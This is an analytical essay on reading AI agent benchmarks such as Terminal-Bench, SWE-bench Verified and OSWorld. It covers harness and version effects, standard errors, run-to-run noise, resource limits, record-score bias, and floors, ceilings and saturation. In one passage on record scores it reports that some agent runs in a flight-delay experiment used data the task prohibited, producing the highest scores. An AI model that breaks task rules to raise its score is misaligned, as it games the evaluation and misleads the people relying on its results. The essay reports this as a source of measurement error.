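Snorkel AI's page gives scores for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, each in two harnesses. One harness is the model company's own (Codex CLI, Claude Code or Gemini CLI), and the other is Terminus 2, which Terminal-Bench supplies for all models. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Company harness: 2.0 → 2.1 | Change | Terminus 2: 2.0 → 2.1 | Change |
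|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.3% → 79.1% | +5.8 | 64.7% → 68.5% | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% → 77.3% | +1.3 | 55.1% → 54.8% | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% → 67.1% | +5.8 | 63.0% → 70.7% | +7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% → 70.1% | +12.1 | 62.9% → 63.8% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8% → 66.1% | +8.3 | 37.8% → 36.9% | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% → 58.5% | +6.6 | 48.0% → 51.5% | +3.5 |
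| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4% → 56.9% | +9.5 | 51.7% → 54.2% | +2.5 |
| Mean change | | +7.1 | | +2.5 |

On version 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in its company's harness and 54.8% in Terminus 2. Which model leads also depends on the harness. GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points when each used its own company's harness, but trailed it by 9 points in Terminus 2.

Much of the gap between Codex and Terminus 2 for OpenAI's models came from speed, because the slower harness ran out of time on many tasks under the normal limit. When Buchanan and colleagues raised the limit to as much as 32 times the original, most of GPT-5.4's gap disappeared, and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank from about 30 points to 5.

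The effect of a harness can also change with the benchmark version. Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in Terminus 2 on version 2.0, but better on 2.1. Therefore, an analyst can't measure the gap between two harnesses once and subtract it from later scores.

A common harness is better for comparing models, but company harnesses are closer to what customers use. Either can support a like-for-like series if the analyst uses it throughout. Because companies revise their harnesses, a series based on them tracks the model and harness together.

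Scores can also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers or acts. Opus 5 scored 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0 at its "max" setting and 36.9% at "high". A chart that compares one model at "high" with its successor at "max" could show a gain of about seven points from the setting alone.

### Joining two versions

If results for each task are available, the simplest solution is to compare scores only on the tasks that did not change. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 share 61 such tasks, and scores on those need no correction if the harness and limits also match.

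Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate how far the revision moved the scores:

1. Find models scored on both versions, with the same harness, effort setting and, ideally, evaluator.
2. Subtract each model's old score from its new one, and average the differences.
3. Add that average to the old scores of models that nobody retested. Use actual new scores wherever they exist.
4. Mark the join on the chart and keep the original scores beside the adjusted ones.
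5. Start a new series if too few models have both scores, the differences vary widely, or the task set is largely new.

Suppose model X scored 60% on version 2.0 and nobody retested it, while its successor Y scored 70% on version 2.1, both using Terminus 2. The apparent gain is 10 points. The seven Terminus 2 changes in the table add up to 17.2 points, an average of about 2.5. Adding this to X's score gives an adjusted score of 62.5%, so the estimated gain is 7.5 points.

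If both models had used company harnesses, the adjustment would have been 7.1 points and the gain only 2.9. Pooling all 14 pairs in the table gives an adjustment of 4.8, which is too small for company harnesses and too large for the other type.

The analyst can test the join by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its new score from the other six. In Terminus 2, these predictions miss by 2.6 points on average. The largest miss is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was predicted to score 64.6% but scored 70.7%. The join therefore adds several points of uncertainty to the estimated gain of 7.5 points, in addition to the chance error in the scores of X and Y. A join this rough can still show a large rise, but it is a poor basis for claiming that progress sped up around the date of the revision.

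The size of the change also depends on how capable the agent is. Across 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues fitted the line

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

which turns 60% into 64.5%. However, the two agents that had scored below 40% lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when the tests are fair. An adjustment based on strong models shouldn't be applied to much weaker ones from earlier years.

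The revision changed agents' scores more than their rankings. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. The revision is therefore a bigger problem for estimating the pace of progress than for comparing rankings, although closely matched agents may still swap places.

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown what work a revision requires. A change in the first number means testers must rerun the affected tasks. A change in the second means they can regrade the files agents already produced, and a change in the third means old results still apply. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes software that applies these rules task by task, so only the affected results need updating.

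Regrading is the cleanest way to link scores, because testers mark the same work under both sets of rules and any difference comes from the grading. Version 4.1 has a regraded score. Snorkel AI describes the same 66 tasks with repaired graders and other improvements to reproducibility in an announcement listed beside its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025).

### Reading a leaderboard

The best-ever scores on a leaderboard can rise because models improve, but also because of better harnesses, higher effort settings or repeated submissions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports 142 entries for that version, each a pairing of a model and a harness. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard keeps only the best pairing for each model. This helps show how well each model can do, but it favours models that people have tried in many harnesses. Picking the highest score also favours lucky runs.

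On version 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.8% in Gemini CLI and 73.9% in Terminus 2. If the first result had been the record and the second had been published a month later, the best-ever line would have risen eight points without a new model.

The date next to an entry can also mislead. Snorkel AI dates the Gemini 3 Pro entries 18 November 2025, six months before version 2.1 existed, so this must be the model's release date. It dates the GPT-5.5 entry 23 April 2026, while the maintainers' Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives 1 May for nearly the same score. A trend chart should use release dates throughout, but the test date is worth recording because it helps identify the harness version.

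Evaluators' setups can differ even when the harness has the same name. Vals AI runs its own tests, and its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists GPT-5.5 at 73.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 68.5% with the Terminus 2 harness. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 is about five points higher and Opus 4.7 is about two points lower. These gaps combine the effect of the repairs in version 2.1 with any difference between the evaluators' setups. Snorkel AI's page also lists two scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 on version 2.1, 70.7% and 65.6%, with no effort setting for either.

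A new evaluator can check its setup by first reproducing a known score. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and documented its hardware.

A score belongs in a series if its record matches the others in every field except the model, the dates and the score itself. The top entry on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard would have this record, with two gaps to fill:

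| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, 66 tasks |
| Scoring rule | Share of tasks resolved |
| Model and release date | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 |
| Harness and its version | Claude Code, version not listed |
| Effort setting | Max |
| Time limit | Eight hours per task |
| Evaluator | Terminal-Bench |
| Test date | Not listed |
| Score | 64.8% ± 3.1 |

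## How large a score difference must be to count

Two scores from a like-for-like series can still differ by chance. The leading Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, 64.8%, would probably have been slightly higher or lower if the maintainers had run the same model again. It would also have changed if they had written another 66 tasks of the same kind or given the agent a machine with less memory.

Adding tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks, and repeating runs averages out the variation between them. Neither corrects for a machine with too little memory, because the shortage pushes every run's score in the same direction.

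### The standard error

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks once each and solves a share p of them. The standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each task contributes 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p), and averaging over n tasks divides that variance by n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tasks. For two scores from separate samples of tasks, the variances add:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

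If two models score 66.4% and 57.9% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, their standard errors are 5.8 and 6.1 points, and the standard error of the difference is 8.4. The gap of 8.5 points is about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 31% of the time. By the usual convention, a difference counts once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors (16.5 points here), which happens only 5% of the time with equally good models.

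The leading models are usually much closer than that. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists the top three at 67.2%, 65.2% and 64.1%, a spread of about two tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27%, a difference of a third of one task.

Counting repeated attempts as separate tasks makes the standard error too small, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Suppose scores of 66.4% and 57.9% come from five attempts at each of 66 tasks, with 219 and 191 successes in 330 attempts. Putting n = 330 into the formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the difference, which makes the gap look significant. The right figure lies between 3.8 points and the 8.4 points given by n = 66. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors can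 more than triple once the analyst accounts for repeated attempts at the same item. The same correction applies when a benchmark takes many tasks from one software project. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data.

Differences that are large enough to count on a small benchmark also tend to be exaggerated. If the true gap in the example were 8 points, an analyst who reported only gaps above 16.5 points would usually report nothing, and any gap they did report would be at least twice the true one. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives this as a reason to distrust the size of an effect from a weak experiment, even when the effect is statistically significant.

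### Task sampling and run-to-run variation

The formula combines two kinds of error. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i, then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term in the sum is task-sampling error, which comes from some tasks being harder for the model than others. The second is run-to-run variation. A model that always solves the same 40 of 66 tasks has no run-to-run variation, but its score still has a standard error of 6.0 points because it might have solved more or fewer of another 66 tasks. A model with a 61% chance of solving each task has the same standard error, all of it from run-to-run variation. Averaging K runs divides only the run-to-run term by K.

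Whether to include task-sampling error depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) accepts leaving it out when only the particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published question list. An analyst who only wants to know which of two models solves more of these 66 tasks can also leave it out. The analyst needs to include it when making claims about terminal work in general or about whether coding is improving faster than desktop use.

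Published error bars don't always include task-sampling error. Wang criticises the paper behind Terminal-Bench for using only run-to-run variation in its confidence intervals. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% ± 2.0, with five attempts per task. For either model, the simple formula gives a standard error of about 3.9 points on 89 tasks, so the published margins look too small to include much of that error.

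Even the full standard error is calculated as if the tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool, so it doesn't account for bias in how designers and companies select them.

### Comparing models task by task

The calculation for two separate samples is too pessimistic when both models attempted the same tasks. A hard task tends to defeat both, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the analyst subtracts one result from the other. For n tasks, the variance of the average difference is

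(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B)/n

The covariance is large when the models succeed and fail on the same tasks. With one attempt per task, only the tasks on which they disagree carry information about which model is better. Suppose A solves 44 of 66 tasks and B solves 38, a gap of 9.1 points. The strength of the evidence depends on how the successes overlap:

| | Strong overlap | Moderate overlap | Little overlap |
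|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 37 | 33 | 25 |
| Only A solves | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| Only B solves | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Neither solves | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| Standard error of the gap | 4.1 points | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Chance of so uneven a split from equal models | 7% | 21% | 38% |

The last row uses McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for pass-or-fail results. If the models are equally good, each task that only one model passes is like a coin toss, and at least seven of eight tosses will land the same way 7% of the time. So even with strong overlap, a nine-point gap based on one attempt per task doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

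Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most benchmarks roughly match the middle column. With one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Readers who can't see the results for each task can therefore use one model's standard error as an estimate. The table below does this for models scoring around 60% and shows the gap needed to reach 1.96 standard errors.

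| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap needed, separate samples | Gap needed, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 16.7 points | 11.8 points |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict score | 108 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| OSWorld | 369 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| WebArena | 812 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Wang checked the shortcut on SWE-bench Verified, but applying it to the desktop and browsing benchmarks is an extrapolation. Even so, a five-point gain that would be convincing on BrowseComp is weak evidence on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Comparing gains on two benchmarks is harder, because the tasks can't be paired across them and the errors in both gains add up.

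Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart when each attempts every problem once and the results aren't paired. Either pairing or averaging repeated attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same model. The difference was meaningless without pairing, 1.7 standard errors with pairing, and 3.5 with pairing and averaging over five successive checkpoints.

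Pairing is valid only if both agents received the same task in the same state. In one of Jarmak's experiments, one agent got a modified codebase and the other got the original under the same task name, so she treated the planned pairing as invalid.

### How much identical runs vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 set-ups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

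The runs varied even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers batch requests can change a word, and all the model's later output depends on that word. On one task about Django's Paginator class, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched within a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

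DeepSWE-preview's results in the R2E-Gym harness allow an estimate of how much error comes from each source. Its score averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The simple formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for one run on 500 tasks. Because variances add, task sampling accounts for about 1.5 points, and unlimited reruns would remove only about 30% of the standard error.

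Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs an evaluator needs. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. To detect a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% level, when runs have a standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

runs. With σ = 1.5 points, this comes to about 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. At the lowest variation they observed, 8 runs would be enough for 1 point, and at the highest it would take 51. This calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed. Thirty-six runs could show that one agent is a point better on these repairs, but not that it is a point better at software repair in general.

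Benchmarks with fewer tasks need more runs to detect the same gain. If Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks were as unpredictable as those of SWE-bench Verified, σ would be about 4.1 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 67 runs. The models in the experiment averaged between 16% and 64%, so evaluators of stronger agents should measure their own σ instead of assuming it is 1.5 points.

Even a few repeated runs can reveal an unreliable comparison. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three runs of each, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task fell to zero.

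Scores vary even more when a single task stands in for a whole benchmark. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents one machine-learning task, improving the code that trains a model to predict late flights. They tested each trained model on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score is the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the 584 runs, 312 tested three harnesses with two models, with 52 runs for each of the six pairings.

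The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs. In a comparison of two harnesses on the same model with three runs each, the weaker one would have scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling two harnesses apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each, which understates the difficulty because they picked the widest gaps after seeing the data. Changing to a larger model had a clearer effect, raising the average by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, but the smaller model would still have scored higher in 28% of comparisons using one run each.

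A benchmark's average score varies less between runs than the result on a single task, because good luck on some tasks partly offsets bad luck on others. This variation matters more in charts of individual tasks, where a model may have solved a new task only by luck.

### When the machine changes the score

Anthropic noticed that its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to how the two systems enforced the memory and processor allowance that the benchmark recommends for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the allowance, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

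Anthropic ran one Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit. The model's scores at those two extremes differed by 6 points, more than chance would explain.

Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed agents were not on track to solve the task. Beyond that point, the extra resources also helped agents solve tasks. Technical failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4.

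One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit can therefore affect which model looks better, as well as how high both score.

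The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for several of its own models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

Repeated runs on the same machine won't reveal this kind of error. If evaluators move to machines with more resources over the years, the change will look like model progress. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the final scores. This reduces the problem for new results, but outside evaluators still have to enforce the limits in the same way.

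### Why record scores are too high

The highest of many noisy scores is usually above that system's true score. Suppose every system has a true score of 60%, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, a single system will score 60%, the best of five about 63.5%, the best of 20 about 65.6% and the best of 100 about 67.5%.

If those 100 results arrived over two years, a line drawn through the records would rise by 7.5 points even though no system had improved. The bias is smaller on a real leaderboard, because most entries are too weak to compete for first place. It still grows with the number of strong entries, so a popular benchmark can seem to improve faster than a neglected one.

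Lucky records also distort the timing of progress. After a lucky 66%, a model with a true score of 64% will probably fail to set a new record, even if its true score is four points above that of any earlier model. The record line stays flat until a much stronger model arrives, then jumps. An analyst could easily read this as a slowdown followed by a burst of progress. If the number of strong entries and the size of the error stayed constant over time, the bias would raise the whole line without changing its average slope much.

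The highest scores can also come from runs that broke the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs used data in ways the task prohibited, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing those 10 runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the spread between the pairings' averages. Keeping them would therefore have badly distorted a trend line through record scores but hardly affected one through averages.

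The simplest remedy is to rerun the record-holder and plot the new score instead of the record. This removes the effect of a lucky run, but not the advantage of a system that happens to suit the benchmark's tasks. Evaluators should also run every model the same number of times and plot the average.

### A decision rule

1. Check that both scores come from like-for-like tests, including the memory and time limits. If the limits are unknown, disregard coding gaps under 3 points.
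2. Include task-sampling error if the claim is about a kind of work, and leave it out only if the claim is about these exact tasks.
3. Use paired results for each task where they exist. Otherwise, use the standard error of one model's score for two models on the same tasks, or combine both errors for separate samples.
4. Count the gap if it is more than about twice its standard error. If it is smaller, record the models as not separated, which is different from showing that they are equal.
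5. Rerun any record before drawing a line through it.

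## What floors and ceilings do to a trend line

Two five-point gains can represent very different amounts of progress, even when both are too large to be due to chance. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they bunch up at the ends of the range, where a model far better than its predecessor may gain only a point or two.

### The S-shaped curve

Early models fail nearly every task in a hard benchmark, and their scores stay close to zero even as they improve. Scores climb quickly once models can solve tasks of middling difficulty, then level off when only the hardest remain. The usual description of this S-shape is the logistic curve,

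p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where p is the score and x depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the benchmark. Solving for x gives the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each extra logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but its effect in points depends on the starting score:

| Starting score | Score after gaining one logit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
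| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

A chart in percentage points shows a slowdown near the top of a benchmark even if models improve at a constant rate. On a chart in logits, the same progress is a straight line.

There is some evidence for the S-shape. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that an S-shaped curve describes the scores models can reach after fine-tuning, plotted against the logarithm of the computing power used in their initial training. The exact shape is less certain, because in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores of 179 models about as well as the logistic curve (R² was 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve, where 1 is a perfect fit).

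The choice of curve matters little in the middle of the range, but it changes what high scores mean. Going from 90% to 96% is the same progress as going from 50% to 56% on the straight line, but the same as going from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, which is about four times as much. Claims about pace that are based on scores above 90% therefore depend on which curve is used, and the data haven't settled that choice.

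Logits also magnify chance errors at the ends of the scale. On a benchmark with 400 tasks, solving one more task adds 0.01 logits to a score of 50% and 0.29 to a score of 99%. The standard error in logits for a score p on n tasks is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.10 at 50%, 0.23 at 95% and 0.50 at 99% on this benchmark. At 0% or 100%, the logit is infinite.

### How task difficulty sets the apparent speed

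Logits straighten a trend line, but two straight lines can still rise at different speeds under the same growth in capability. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows for this:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes with capability. The formula resembles those of item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with exam questions. As *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains, the simplest version gives every question a slope of 1, while a more flexible version estimates a slope for each.

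A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can solve one will soon solve most of the others, so the score rises quickly. In a simple case, a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its capability and fails the rest. If the difficulties follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with standard deviation s, the slope is α = 1.81/s, so tripling the spread cuts the slope to a third.

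Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 2.77 logits, or 2.77/α units of capability, where α is the benchmark's slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year on its scale. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope of 1 would take about five years to go from 20% to 80%, and one with a slope of 3 would take about 20 months.

Whether a benchmark should use tasks of similar or varied difficulty depends on its purpose. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that tasks of similar difficulty detect small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of capability. Varied tasks cover a wider range, but there are fewer at each level, so the results are noisier.

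In the following invented example, only the slopes differ. Capability grows by 0.5 units a year in both kinds of work, and both benchmarks have the same difficulty.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Logits gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (slope 3) | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Desktop use (slope 1) | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 0.5 |

When scores are plotted in points, coding starts far behind the other benchmark, catches up, quickly moves ahead and then seems to level off. In logits, both lines are straight, but coding still appears to improve three times as fast. Dividing each gain in logits by that benchmark's slope gives the correct rate for both, 0.5 units a year.

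So unequal gains, whether in points or logits, aren't enough to show divergence. The evidence is stronger if the gains still differ after an analyst divides each one by its benchmark's slope. To estimate the slopes, the analyst needs scores from models tested on many of the same benchmarks and has to fit all the curves at once.

Even without knowing the slopes, an analyst can learn from changes in the ratio between the gains. If two kinds of work improve at the same pace, the ratio of their gains in logits stays constant, at 3 to 1 in the example. If coding gained three times as many logits as desktop use one year and an equal number the next, either their relative pace changed or something about the tests did. A constant ratio doesn't show that the paces are equal, because the ratio would also stay constant if capability grew twice as fast in one field every year.

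A third kind of evidence is a score that stays flat or falls in the middle of its range while another rises. If both scores tracked the same growth in capability, a difference in their slopes couldn't explain that pattern.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that several benchmarks may saturate in quick succession because they have steep slopes or are similar in difficulty, even if progress is not accelerating.

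### Ceilings below 100%

If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible because of errors, the highest honest score is 90%. A model that scores 85% has then solved 94% of what can be solved. For a benchmark with a ceiling c, the corrected logit of a score s is

ln(s/(c − s))

Correcting for the ceiling matters most when scores are close to it. A rise from 80% to 85% equals 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 0.75 if it is 90%. A rise from 20% to 30% equals 0.54 logits with the 100% ceiling and 0.56 with the 90% one, so an analyst can ignore the ceiling at those scores.

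The assumed ceiling can greatly change the size of a gain, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500. If all of them were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and the rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% would be a gain of 1.25 logits, compared with 0.35 if the ceiling were 100%. The ceiling was probably higher than 83.6%, because GPT-5.2 solved some tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. An analyst should report the gain under both ceilings.

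Repairing faulty tasks raises the ceiling. If errors had made 10% of OSWorld's tasks impossible, the score of a model that solved all the others would rise from 90% to 100% after the repairs, even though the model hadn't improved.

An analyst without an audit can try to estimate the ceiling from the scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this for pass rates during training by fitting an S-curve and estimating its upper limit as part of the fit. The method needs scores from where the curve has begun to flatten, because curves with ceilings of 90% and 100% look nearly the same lower down.

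Some tasks also have a ceiling because the instructions don't contain enough information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, distinguishes context the model wasn't given, such as a codebase or a client's preferences, from matters of taste that have no fixed answer. A model could get the missing context by asking, as when an agent in OSWorld 2.0 consults the simulated user, but nothing could settle a matter of taste.

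Majumdar supports the theory by comparing kinds of benchmark. On maths benchmarks where the top models score close together, the top scores are near perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top models also score close together, but well below the maximum. The theory predicts this pattern, but slow progress in writing would also produce it. For paid work, where clients' tastes matter, a flat line at 70% could therefore be either a ceiling or a real delay.

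### Floors

Near the bottom of the scale, models can improve a great deal without any change in score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A model can also score zero by chance. If a model tries each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 once and fails them all, then at 95% confidence its true success rate could still be as high as 4.4%.

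Strict scoring gives credit only when an agent passes every checkpoint in a task, so scores stay near the floor for longer. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task. If an agent passed each one independently with probability q, its strict score would be q²⁷. Raising q from 50% to 80% would lift the strict score from almost zero to only 0.2%, while raising q from 80% to 95% would lift it to 25%. From the strict score alone, the agent would seem to have suddenly learned to do the work.

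Real agents' successes are less evenly spread than this. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of checkpoints on average. If passing one checkpoint were independent of passing the others, its strict score would be practically zero, but it was 20.6%. The effect is therefore weaker than in the example, but a partial score still records early progress better.

Other floors lie above zero because an agent can score without doing the task. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25%, and Kearns uses a logistic curve that starts from the guessing rate. The floor is less obvious on agent benchmarks. On OSWorld, the right answer to 30 of the 369 tasks is to declare them impossible, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score 8%. A score of around 10% on OSWorld may reflect very little skill with a computer.

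With a floor f and a ceiling c, the share of the usable range that a model has covered is

(s − f)/(c − f)

The analyst should calculate this share first and then take its logit.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, including SWE-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and chance error could account for the differences between them. If chance error could account for the differences but the scores are not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. A flat trend line on a stagnated benchmark may reflect a real slowdown, but on a saturated one it gives almost no information about capability.

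Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small relative to that error and 0 when the gap is relatively large. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

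By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. After adjusting for age, they found no significant association between citation count and saturation.

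The result for test size comes partly from how the index is calculated. Larger tests have smaller standard errors, so the same gap in scores produces a larger R and a lower index. The association therefore doesn't show that models take longer to master large tests. The advice to write more tasks is still useful, because a larger test separates models better.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping the test questions private gave no clear protection against saturation, and they reject the hypothesis that privacy helps. Their sample includes only four private benchmarks, which is too few to reject it. If private benchmarks saturated at a rate of 24%, half the average, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, which would make privacy look useless.

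The index also doesn't separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, a mixed set that its maintainers update regularly, the top five were within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%, and the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation, but LiveBench is still among the 29.

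### How sensitive the index is

Suppose the best model solves 85% of 400 tasks and the fifth-best solves 80%. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20)/n)

With n = 400, the standard error is 2.7 points, so R is 1.86 and the index is 0.03, which indicates low saturation. But by default, Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root, which here is 20. The standard error then becomes 12 points, R falls to 0.42, and the index rises to 0.84, so the same two scores indicate high saturation.

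In general, the full-sample index is the default index raised to the power √n. That makes it possible to recalculate the examples the researchers published:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth | Index, default | Index, full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
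| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, which is reasonable for ranking benchmarks of very different sizes. The ranking is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the five categories. The order of the benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the count of 29, which would be lower with the full samples.

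The full sample is the better starting point for deciding whether a particular benchmark can still separate models. Using 20 instead of 400 as the sample size would be right only if the tasks overlapped so much that all 400 contained as much information as 20 independent ones. Tasks from the same software project do overlap, but that much overlap would be extreme. Even so, a low index doesn't guarantee a clear difference. The gap in the example is 1.86 standard errors even with all 400 tasks, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

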